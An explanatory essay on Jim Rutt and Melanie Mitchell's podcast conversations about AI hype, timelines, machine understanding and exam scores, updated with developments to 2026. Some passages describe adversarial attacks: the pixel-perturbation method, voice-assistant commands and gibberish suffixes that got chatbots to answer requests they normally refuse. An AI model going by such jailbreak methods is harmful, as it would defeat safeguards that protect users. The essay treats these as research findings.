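# Jim Rutt and Melanie Mitchell on AI hype and machine understanding

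## The three conversations and how far the two disagreed

Between December 2019 and March 2023, Jim Rutt, a retired technology executive, recorded three conversations about artificial intelligence (AI) with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for his podcast, The Jim Rutt Show. In that time, AI went from a technology known mainly for sorting pictures and winning board games to one that wrote essays and computer code on request. Mitchell doubted throughout that such systems understand things as people do, or that human-level AI was close. Rutt was often more hopeful, but the two had known each other for years and mostly agreed.

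Mitchell studied physics, mathematics and astronomy, then read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and machines, and persuaded Hofstadter to take her on as a graduate student. She wrote Copycat for him, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters, and finished her doctorate in 1990. She later wrote a textbook on genetic algorithms and a popular introduction to complexity science. Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, explains the field to lay readers without equations. She taught at Portland State University and by 2023 was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico.

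Rutt ran Network Solutions, which operated the .com, .net and .org internet domains until Verisign bought it in 2000. He retired in 2001 and started writing programs that evolved neural networks, and he cheerfully told Mitchell that he had stolen the genetic part from her textbook. From 2002 to 2004 he was a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, where, according to Virginia Tech, evolutionary AI was among his subjects. Rutt says he was the institute's chairman from 2009 to 2012. He later argued for evolutionary methods to Mitchell, whose textbook he had learned from.

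The first episode of The Jim Rutt Show with Mitchell, *Melanie Mitchell on the Elements of AI*, came out on 6 January 2020 and covered her 2019 book. A 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, in which Mitchell traced the field's over-optimism to four fallacies, prompted the second, *Melanie Mitchell on Why AI is Hard*. They recorded the third, *Melanie Mitchell on AI Measurement and Understanding*, at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They discussed what exam scores measure in a machine and a paper on understanding that Mitchell had written with David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell also appeared in October 2020 with Jessica Flack, another professor there, but that episode, *Jessica Flack & Melanie Mitchell on Complexity*, was about complexity and COVID. The 2023 episode appears to have been her last. Rutt died in May 2026, according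 to The Whirl's *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)* (2026).

### Some terms

Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights and passes the results on, and the last layer produces an answer. At first the weights are random and the answers worthless. The training program measures the error, L, and works out which direction of change in each weight w would reduce it. It then moves the weight a small step in that direction, from w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and after enough repetitions the answers become good.

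A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Mitchell explained the first stage in 2021 with an unfinished sentence about driving a car somewhere, where a shop would be a plausible ending but an avocado wouldn't. Training on billions of documents adjusts the network's weights until its predictions mostly fit the text.

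Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do the range of mental tasks people can do, though definitions vary. In the first conversation Mitchell called every AI program ever written narrow, and Rutt agreed. The word "narrow" doesn't quite fit a language model, which can translate, write code and draft a letter. This is one reason the 2023 conversation feels so different from the first.

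### What they agreed on in 2020

They began by complaining that journalists, and even good academics outside computer science, had come to treat deep learning as the whole of AI. For decades, most of the field had worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write out rules and facts by hand. Many of the systems that impressed people in 2020 also combined deep learning with other methods. Mitchell's example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. It paired deep networks with tree search, a much older technique that works through possible moves and replies.

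Both also disliked how opaque the networks were. An engineer can trace why a rule-based program refused a loan by reading its rules, but a deep network has only millions of numbers to inspect. Mitchell brought up the European Union's data protection law, which gives people affected by an automated decision a right to an explanation. She wondered what would count as one, since handing over the source code and all the data would tell the applicant almost nothing. Facebook's automated system had kept rejecting Rutt's advertisements for an uncontroversial science episode, and when he complained enough to reach a person, nobody there could tell him why.

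The networks were also easy to fool. Gradient descent computes how to change each weight to make the error smaller. An attacker who knows the weights can hold them fixed and compute how to change each *pixel* to make the error larger. One simple method changes every pixel x to x + ε·sign(∂L/∂x), where L is the error and ε is a shift too small for the eye to notice. Each change has little effect alone, but there may be hundreds of thousands of them, all increasing the error, and together they can change the network's answer. In Mitchell's example, a network labels a picture as an ostrich when any person would still call it a school bus. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They have also made images that look like static to people but get a confident label from a network, noises that a voice assistant treats as a command, and sentences that a translation program gets wrong in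 a way the attacker chose.

Mitchell concluded that the network had learned some pattern that happened to go with the right labels, rather than the concept of a bus, because a change no person can see could make it label a bus an ostrich. Researchers had therefore read too much into high accuracy on ordinary pictures. Most of what she later argued about language models and exams developed from this idea.

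Finally, both were wrong about how long the AI hype would last. Rutt, who invested in young companies, had begun to see AI added to business plans that had no use for it, including those of breweries, and took this as a sign that the boom was nearly over. Mitchell said a new AI winter, one of the field's periodic collapses in confidence and funding, wouldn't surprise her. The boom kept growing, and by the third conversation Rutt was putting Microsoft's stake in OpenAI alone at $15 billion.

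### Rutt's case for feedback and evolution

Rutt thought the networks were brittle because they lacked feedback. In nearly all of them, signals run one way, from input to output. He cited an estimate that the human visual system has perhaps ten times as many connections running back from later stages to earlier ones as running forward. Some of these backward connections run from very high levels to very low ones. The few feedback loops AI researchers had added were short. He argued that brittleness would be close to impossible to cure until networks had real long-range feedback.

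Mitchell thought this was probably true but named two obstacles. Neuroscientists don't really know what all the feedback in the brain is for, and networks that include feedback are much harder to train. Training is harder because, to adjust a weight inside a loop, gradient descent has to carry the error signal back through every pass of the loop, multiplying it each time. Over many passes, the signal tends to either shrink toward zero or grow uncontrollably.

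Rutt saw that as a reason to change the training method. He compared researchers' attachment to gradient descent to a man looking for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. His alternative was evolution. The programmer creates a population of networks with different weights, scores each one on the task, discards the worst, copies the best with random changes, perhaps mixing parts of two parents, and repeats. Because the method needs only a score, it works even on networks full of loops, and it can change the wiring as well as the weights. It is also easy to split across many cheap processors, since each candidate can have its own. Around 2001, Rutt had used it to evolve networks that learned Othello by playing against each other, and they became fairly good. He called it the weakest method available as well as the most general.

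Mitchell was enthusiastic about this but a little more cautious. She said genetic algorithms had been around almost as long as AI and had lost support because they never worked well across a wide range of problems. But neural networks had also looked like a failed idea until computing became cheap, and perhaps evolutionary methods had needed the same change. She had just returned from the biggest machine learning conference, where several keynote speakers had urged researchers to reconsider these methods, and she thought they might be one of the next frontiers.

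This was a poor forecast of what would drive the next few years. The language models that followed were transformers, in which signals run forward through the layers each time the network produces a piece of text, and developers trained them with gradient descent. Evolution was less effective at this scale because scoring a candidate network yields only a single number, while one pass of gradient descent gives a direction of change for every weight. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and making random changes to that many is a very slow way to find out which changes help.

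Rutt noticed that the models were the kind of machine he had criticised. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, he described them as fixed feed-forward networks, made once and unable to learn from later input, but still called them surprising. Mitchell mentioned claims that something like learning happens inside a model while it processes a prompt, though neither of them had looked into this closely.

Still, there is some support for Rutt's hunch that feedback matters, though hardly for the wiring he had in mind. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece goes back in as input. A long answer is therefore a kind of loop, but it runs through the written text rather than through connections inside the network. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on this, training models to write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and it has helped a great deal with mathematics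 and programming.

Brittleness also persisted. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published near-gibberish strings that, when added to a request, got several commercial chatbots to give answers they would normally refuse. Rutt's theory predicts this, but so does Mitchell's simpler one, that the networks learn patterns other than the intended ones. Hers doesn't depend on which way the signals run, since a network full of feedback could also learn the wrong pattern.

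Evolutionary methods did prove useful, though not in the role Rutt had in mind. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become parents of the next round. Among other things, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. The loop is recognisably the one in Mitchell's textbook, but it works because the changes are no longer random. They come from a model that gradient descent has trained to write plausible code.

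### Where they did differ

Rutt and Mitchell disagreed most clearly about how humanlike an AI has to be. Rutt accepted the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's evidence that human reasoning relies on emotion. One of Damasio's patients, who had lost his emotions to brain damage, could no longer decide what to have for breakfast. But Rutt said this was a fact about people, and a machine might reason in some other way. He also thought consciousness was unnecessary, even for superintelligence. Mitchell wasn't sure about consciousness, but she thought most of the evidence was against him on emotion. Her best argument was that a self-driving car has to deal with pedestrians and other drivers, so it needs a deep understanding of what people want and feel. She didn't know whether a machine with nothing like feelings of its own could have that. The argument is much weaker for work that doesn't involve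 people. Mitchell more or less granted this in 2023, when she noted that AlphaGo had beaten everyone at Go without caring about winning.

They also gave different weight to good results. Rutt wanted to judge the models by their work, and suggested having first-year lawyers and GPT write the same routine briefs for law professors to grade blind. Mitchell expected the models to be useful for such tasks, and used one herself to write bits of code, but she resisted inferring an underlying ability from a good performance. When a person passes a test, we can guess what else that person can do because we know roughly how people work, but nobody had shown that the same guesses hold for a language model. The disagreement mattered less in practice, because Mitchell wanted a human editor on anything with real stakes, and Rutt wouldn't have sent an unchecked filing to a court either.

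How like language models are *people*? Rutt liked to say that the great lesson of these systems was that humans are far more like them than anyone had thought, and admitted that he said it partly to provoke. It was a change of tune. Talking about GPT-3 on The Jim Rutt Show in 2021, he was the one who said that it had no grasp of meaning and that neural networks were just very fancy statistics, and Mitchell was the one who pointed out that people disputed the first claim. (On the second, she noted that some would say the same of humans, and that she disagreed.)

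Mitchell's answer in 2023 was maybe, maybe not. She agreed that prediction is a large part of human thought, and cited work by the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko showing that activity in the brain's language areas can be mapped onto the internal states of language models. But those areas handle the form of language, such as grammar and syntax. People also connect words to bodily sensation and physical experience, which the models lacked. Rutt started to ask what would happen if someone connected the models to that kind of experience. Mitchell thought it was an open question whether language alone might be rich enough to give a model a working sense of physics, and that experiments would have to settle it.

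## Why Mitchell doubted short timelines, and how the doubts have fared

Mitchell's case against short timelines is mostly historical. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) pointed out that researchers had made confident forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s, and that the forecasts had failed. She thought the forecasters had gone wrong because they held mistaken ideas about intelligence, and she described four of these, which experts in 2021 still held. So there is good reason to doubt any expert's claim that human-level AI is a few years away.

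This argument is about how far to trust forecasters, not when human-level AI will arrive. Mitchell thought such AI was quite possible to build. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2021, Rutt answered with Amara's law, which says that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Mitchell said that might be true of AI, but nobody knew how long the long run was. That's a fair reply, but if we understand intelligence too poorly to know that AGI is near, we can't know that it is far off either. Mitchell leaned toward far off, repeating a remark that general AI was a hundred Nobel prizes away, though she said she didn't know if that was true. She added that the field needed a science of intelligence more than it needed engineering.

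### Springs and winters

In an AI spring, apparent breakthroughs attract money, new companies and grand forecasts. A winter follows when the promised systems don't arrive. Mitchell began the story in 1958, when the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within ten or fifteen years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky thought a generation would be enough.

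The perceptron turned out to have severe limits. A simple one with two inputs outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than some threshold b. No choice of weights and threshold makes it output yes only when one input is 1 and the other is 0. For it to output yes in both of those cases, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than b. For it to output no when both inputs are 0, b can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than b, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of such results in 1969. Gloomy official reports followed in Britain and the United States, and both countries cut funding. Another layer of weights removes this particular limit, and today's deep networks have many layers. So the first winter came from the failure of certain designs, which people at the time couldn't easily distinguish from the failure of the whole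 idea.

The next AI spring came in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied. They failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense without realizing it, and so never wrote it down. Rutt's friends tried to recruit him into companies that made computers for the programming language Lisp. He turned them down because he thought corporate technology departments had too few people clever enough to program in it. The companies collapsed by the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

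Deep learning started the current AI spring around 2010. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the cycle of springs and winters would probably continue, but so far no winter has followed. AI has more paying customers now than it did in the 1980s. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, listed rapidly growing AI revenue first among its seven pieces of evidence about timelines. AI investment could still crash, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the technology had failed.

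### Four mistaken ideas about intelligence

Mitchell criticised the idea that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that every impressive system is a step toward general AI. People had said this about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, about its quiz-show program Watson and about GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought common sense was the barrier to all such efforts. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent decades trying to supply common sense by hand, using logical statements such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Mitchell told Rutt that it hadn't really worked.

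Deep Blue and Watson still look like good examples of the fallacy, but GPT-3 doesn't. OpenAI got from GPT-3 to ChatGPT and GPT-4 by enlarging the same kind of network and training it further, and the results could do many tasks that nobody had trained them for separately. Someone can deny that these systems have general intelligence and still accept that GPT-3 was a step toward something much more general. The monkey comparison is easy to apply in hindsight, but in 2021 it gave no way to tell which of the three systems would lead to something more general.

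People also assume that what is hard for them must be hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could play checkers like an adult but couldn't see and move like a one-year-old. He thought this was because perception and movement have a billion years of evolution behind them and run unconsciously, so we don't notice how much work they take, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. This was why Mitchell was amused by a prediction from Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, that AI would soon be able to do almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2020, she said Ng had no clue how much people do in that second.

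DeepMind had called Go one of the most challenging domains, and Mitchell liked the psychologist Gary Marcus's reply that charades is much harder for a machine, although a six-year-old can play it. A player has to act and to guess what other people are thinking. Rutt preferred a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a random American kitchen. Mitchell wasn't sure she could pass it herself. Rutt also described a war game he had worked on, which has about 10⁶⁰ possible moves each turn, compared with perhaps 250 in Go. A person can play it tolerably after a dozen games, but he was sure that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, would make no progress at it. A large number of possible moves doesn't prove much by itself, though. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar, which started by learning from records of human games, had reached grandmaster level at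 the video game StarCraft II, which has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

Mitchell herself was most wrong about conversation. The paper listed it, along with walking down a crowded pavement, among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, and she told Rutt that a chat like theirs was way beyond current AI. ChatGPT came out less than two years later, in November 2022, and it can carry on such a conversation, whether or not it understands what it says. Yet Moravec's explanation might have led her to expect this, since language is recent by evolutionary standards. People have also written down an enormous amount of it, and nobody has made a comparable record of the muscle movements involved in making coffee.

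Her next complaint was about the names used in AI. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who called part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He suggested they call it G0034 and see if they could still convince anyone that it understood. He called such names wishful mnemonics, and Mitchell found them throughout AI. IBM said that Watson could "read" medical texts, and DeepMind said that AlphaGo had a "goal". Mitchell even questioned the word "learning", because a person who has learned to open one door can usually open another with a different doorknob, and robots struggled with that. The names of tests could also mislead. When programs outscored people on a set of language tasks called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, news outlets ran headlines saying that machines now understood language better than humans.

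Rutt said this wasn't really a fallacy, and Mitchell agreed that it was more like a cousin of one. Strictly, he was right, because a fallacy is a bad step in an argument. A name isn't a step, though it can lead people to skip one. Rutt added that he had become cynical enough to treat such names as a sign of the opposite. That may be healthy in an investor, but a name is no better evidence against a program than for it.

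Mitchell got the most hate mail for arguing that intelligence isn't all in the brain. Most AI researchers had treated the body as a source of input and an outlet for output. Some had estimated when human-level AI would be feasible by comparing hardware with the brain. According to one 2020 report, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Mitchell cited psychologists who think that people build even abstract concepts out of bodily ones, as when we speak of a *warm* welcome. Her critics replied that Stephen Hawking did brilliant physics while almost completely paralysed, and that people stay intelligent if they lose an arm but not if they lose their head. She called these arguments specious. The Hawking argument does miss the point, since he had about two decades of ordinary bodily life before he fell ill.

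Emotion came up here too, and Rutt raised his objection that an AI might not have to resemble people at all. Mitchell answered that nobody knew whether a purely rational being like Mr Spock of *Star Trek* was even possible. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises one of her talks, goes a little further, saying that it would be hasty to dismiss such traits as quirks of human design, because any general intelligence might need them to some degree. That is possible, but the evidence comes from humans and other animals, all of which have bodies. Emotion plays a large part in how people choose, as the case of Damasio's patient suggests, but AlphaGo chooses its moves using a numerical estimate of its chance of winning.

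Mitchell used the same reasoning against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. His famous example is a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. She replied that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can exist apart from emotion and culture. This is well supported as a description of people, but it is a weak reason to think the paperclip machine impossible, because psychologists and neuroscientists haven't studied minds of that kind.

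### Self-driving cars

Mitchell opened the 2021 paper with dated forecasts about self-driving cars, none of which came true. In 2015 *The Guardian* told readers that they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. *Business Insider* expected ten million self-driving cars on the road by then, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year.

She had explained why on The Jim Rutt Show in 2020. A car's vision system learns from labelled examples of things it is likely to encounter, such as dogs, bins and stop signs. But it may also encounter a traffic light that stays red for five minutes, or a snowman in the middle of the road. Each of these situations is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that an unusual one is always likely to come up, a problem AI researchers call the long tail.

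Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles on average. It will then meet something strange about every thousand miles. If its developers train it on ten million miles of driving, the chance that a given kind never appeared is about e⁻¹, or 37%. About 3,700 kinds are therefore still new to the car, and it will meet one of them roughly every 2,700 miles. Training on four times as much driving would cut the unseen share to about 2%. In reality, more driving would help less, because some events are far rarer than others and new ones keep appearing however far the cars drive. People handle most of these events with common sense.

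Mitchell predicted that companies would deal with the problem by redefining "self-driving". The cars would run only in fully mapped parts of a city, would stay off the road in some weather, and might need limits on where pedestrians could go. Rutt said that anything less than level 5, at which a car drives itself everywhere in all conditions, was uninteresting and probably dangerous. Both worried that the human in a partly automated car would stop paying attention and fail to take over in time.

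This was a good prediction. By 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and a few other American cities, always within a mapped service area. Pedestrians, however, faced no new restrictions. Rutt was too dismissive of anything short of level 5. A level 4 car needs no human to take over as long as it stays within its limits, which is enough for a taxi service.

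Rutt thought self-driving cars only had to be safer than human drivers, but Mitchell expected the public to demand more, partly because the cars made strange mistakes. Teslas on Autopilot, for example, had been running into stopped fire engines. There was too little data in 2020 to say whether the cars or people were safer. Rutt put American road deaths at about one per 80 million miles, and all the self-driving tests in the world had covered only about that distance. Mitchell suggested looking at nonfatal accidents, which are much more common. In 2025 Waymo's researchers did this for more than 50 million driverless miles and found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable roads. The optimists of 2015 were right that the technology would work, but even taxi services in a few cities arrived several years later than they had predicted.

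### Mathematics, radiology and the forecasts of late 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) forecast that 2026 would probably bring AI systems able to work out novel insights, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. Altman runs OpenAI and has every reason to be optimistic, but his forecast for 2026 was correct. By that summer an AI model had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model combined two parts of mathematics in a way that hardly anyone had tried. Even Altman expected the insights before the robots, as Moravec would have.

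Mitchell discussed the result in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a July interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz. She said she would never have imagined that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get this far, and she was willing to call the solution creative. But she wondered how much of it was search. Decades earlier, Lenat had written a program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred, and a human had to pick out the few interesting ones. She also wondered whether mathematics would turn out like chess, since Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 hadn't led to much in other fields. She thought her old principle, that things people find hard are easy for machines, still applied to pure mathematics, which looks to us like the height of intelligence.

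Larger results came soon after the interview. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, followed in November.

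These results weaken the comparison with Lenat's program, because a computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof and no human had to sort it from the junk. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker too, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the language models that do mathematics also write software and answer questions about law. Mitchell more or less made this point when Strogatz reminded her of an Atari-playing program that failed if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. She said that program had learned only one game, while language models have trained on so much that it's hard to know what transfer would mean for them. The results also count against the stronger claims about embodiment. Mitchell mentioned George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez's view that the body is an important part of understanding mathematics. If they're right, a system without a body can apparently get what it needs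 from the writings of people who have one.

Mathematics has an unusual advantage, though, because a machine can check a proof. Mitchell noted that even in physics many questions are badly formulated and have nothing like a proof at the end. The problems in most jobs are even less well defined and harder to check. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, because AI would take over the work within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although software beats doctors on some tests of reading scans. Mitchell's explanation is that a job is more than a list of separate tasks. Hinton's forecast was plainly wrong, but the shortage doesn't prove Mitchell's explanation, because it also depends on how many scans doctors order and who may legally sign the report.

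Attempts to have AI run businesses provide more direct evidence. Wiblin (2026), who presented the 80,000 Hours episode, described how AI managers at a real café and a shop still struggled when they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He called the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

Rutt's later remarks on AGI were fairly cautious. In Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), he called language models the biggest innovation since the personal computer, but put the consensus date for AGI perhaps twenty years off, with some people saying five. He thought language models alone couldn't set off a runaway process in which each AI designs a smarter one, and would have to be part of a larger system that included memory, symbolic AI and evolutionary methods. Two years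 later, Fortune (2025) reported a similar view from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. The systems of 2026 only partly support this view. Developers do surround the models with tools and run many copies together, but a language model still does most of the reasoning. In February 2026, three months before he died, Rutt discussed AI in The Jim Rutt Show's *Worldviews* (2026) as a potential third major transition, after language and science.

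By then others were much bolder. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers to expect rapid change (Clark 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Mitchell had warned in 2020 that AI researchers hype their work because they want funding, believe the hype, or both. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

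Mitchell's first-step objection applies here, because the forecast goes from progress at one kind of work to success at nearly all of it. But the comparison to a monkey climbing a tree is weaker for AI research, because an AI that speeds up the research helps build its successors, whereas the monkey's climb does nothing to help build the rocket. How much this matters depends on whether faster research also solves the messy work that Wiblin described, or whether that needs slow experience in the real world.

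Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, debated the question on 27 November in "AI researchers debate what we should do next", an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In 2021, Mitchell illustrated the field's new optimism with surveys in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. The definitions differ somewhat, but Erdil's date, which makes him a sceptic in 2026, is at the early end of that range.

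## What understanding means and whether exam scores show it

Mitchell and Rutt also discussed whether a system that does a task well understands it. This question is harder to settle than forecasters' arguments about what AI will be able to do, partly because people mean different things by "understand".

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 33* (2020), Mitchell roughly defined understanding a story as building a mental model of it, an internal representation that you can use to predict things and answer questions. Her example was a story about a child who runs a race barefoot and wins. You know that the child wanted to win, came first and wasn't wearing socks, and that their feet probably hurt afterwards. You infer all this, though it isn't stated in the story, from what you already know about races, feet and rough ground.

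She thought Google Translate had no such model. In one of her test stories, a man storms out of a restaurant and the waitress calls after him about the bill. Google Translate's French version turned the bill into a piece of legislation. People make translation mistakes too, but someone picturing a restaurant wouldn't make this one.

These were good tests in 2020, but they are too easy now. Current language models can answer the questions about the race and translate the bill correctly. Either they have acquired mental models, or a system can pass such tests without them. Mitchell's definition is about what happens inside a system, so we can't tell which from right answers alone.

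### The two camps

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described a research community split into two camps. One camp held that large language models really understand language, though not yet as well as people do. The other held that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. One scholar in this camp thought the models were more like libraries than thinking agents.

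In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. The disagreement is striking because the statement was a weak claim about what is possible in principle. Rutt wanted someone to repeat the survey because recent models had puzzled many people.

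The optimists relied heavily on test scores, and Mitchell and Krakauer used an older model, Google's BERT, to show how scores can mislead. In one test, BERT had to pick which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer did, BERT did little better than guessing. It had used a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers without the concept the test was meant to measure.

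Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that much larger models could find shortcuts too subtle for people to notice, perhaps in any test. This is possible but very hard to refute. If any success might be due to an undiscovered shortcut, no score could count as evidence of understanding. They saw part of this difficulty and asked whether it would still make sense to talk of shortcuts if a model's correlations could do everything that human understanding does.

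### Compression and AlphaFold

Mitchell and Krakauer thought human understanding consists of compressed models of cause and effect. Ptolemy described the motions of the planets with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a single law of gravity. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*, from 2023, Mitchell suggested that people need such abstractions because they can hold very little in working memory, whereas GPT-4 could take in about 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at once. Rutt agreed that such bottlenecks force animals to find small rules that cover many cases, and he thought language models were under no such pressure.

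Language models do face strong pressure to compress, because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically almost the same job. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a programmer can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/100 takes nearly seven. The first stage of training reduces the total number of bits. But this needn't lead to anything like Newton's law, because a network with a trillion weights also has room for far more special cases than a person could keep in mind.

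AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, made Mitchell more open to the idea that machines might have their own kind of understanding. It uses correlations between known sequences and structures, without a model of the physical forces that fold proteins. She told Rutt that AlphaFold didn't understand proteins as we do but was certainly better at predicting their structure. She and Krakauer therefore proposed that there are several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. Statistical models work best where there is a huge amount of data and performance matters most, and human understanding where data are scarce and the causes are clear.

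*Understanding Understanding* (2024) pointed out that Mitchell and Krakauer hadn't defined understanding or explained how to test for it. It proposed judging a person or a machine by its answers. An agent understands a subject if it answers enough questions well and avoids ridiculous answers, though it may get some wrong or admit that it doesn't know. You can test this by asking a random sample of questions. If at least 1% of a system's answers are ridiculous, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This approach doesn't address Mitchell's question about what is going on inside, but it can be carried out in practice.

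### Can a model learn about the world from text?

While he and Mitchell were writing the paper, Krakauer argued that people use a model of physics when they read about a situation, and that language models have nothing similar. Mitchell thought the question was still open. Rutt said that five years earlier a lot of people would have ruled out learning physics from language alone. He said that building in a video game's physics engine had helped Josh Tenenbaum's work at MIT on programs meant to think like a toddler. He also looked forward to showing a model a glass that had fallen off a table and asking why it fell.

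Researchers have since found evidence on both sides. Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard trained a small GPT-type network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the rules or describe the board, but the network learned to make legal moves almost every time. Li's team then trained a second, simpler network to work out what was on each square from the numbers inside the first one, and it made few errors. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the first network chose moves that were legal in the new position. So it was using something like a board to choose its moves. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the numbers inside Llama 2, which Meta had trained on text.

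Keyon Vafa and colleagues got less encouraging results in 2024. They trained a network on the turns that taxis took through Manhattan, and it learned to give directions that were nearly always valid. But when they reconstructed the street map from its directions, it was full of streets that couldn't exist. The network also did much worse when it had to take detours. In 2025 Vafa's group trained another network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on them, its answers didn't follow Newton's law. They implied a different law for each sample of solar systems, so in Mitchell and Krakauer's terms the network was closer to Ptolemy than to Newton.

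Apart from Llama 2, these were small networks trained on one kind of data, so the results don't show how well a leading model understands a falling glass. They do show that a network trained only to predict sequences can build a model of what lies behind them, and that this model can be badly wrong even when the predictions are good. Mitchell's later position is roughly consistent with this. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she contrasted LeCun's view that language alone will never be enough with that of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that predicting text teaches a network about the world and even about people's hopes. She concluded that whatever world models the systems have, if any, "are not like ours", because the systems' errors are strange and hard to predict. People's models have gaps too, though. In experiments around 1980, many students thought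 that a ball leaving a curved tube would keep curving.

### What an exam score measures

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published the model's scores on a long list of exams, and most were very high. Mitchell didn't dispute the scores, but she doubted that they predicted as much about a model as they would about a person.

Rutt's example of such a prediction was that someone who has passed the medical exams can probably take out your tonsils without killing you. This works for people, though not perfectly, because examiners can assume that candidates haven't memorised Wikipedia and that those who can solve a problem can usually solve it when it is reworded. Neither assumption is safe for a model trained on much of the internet.

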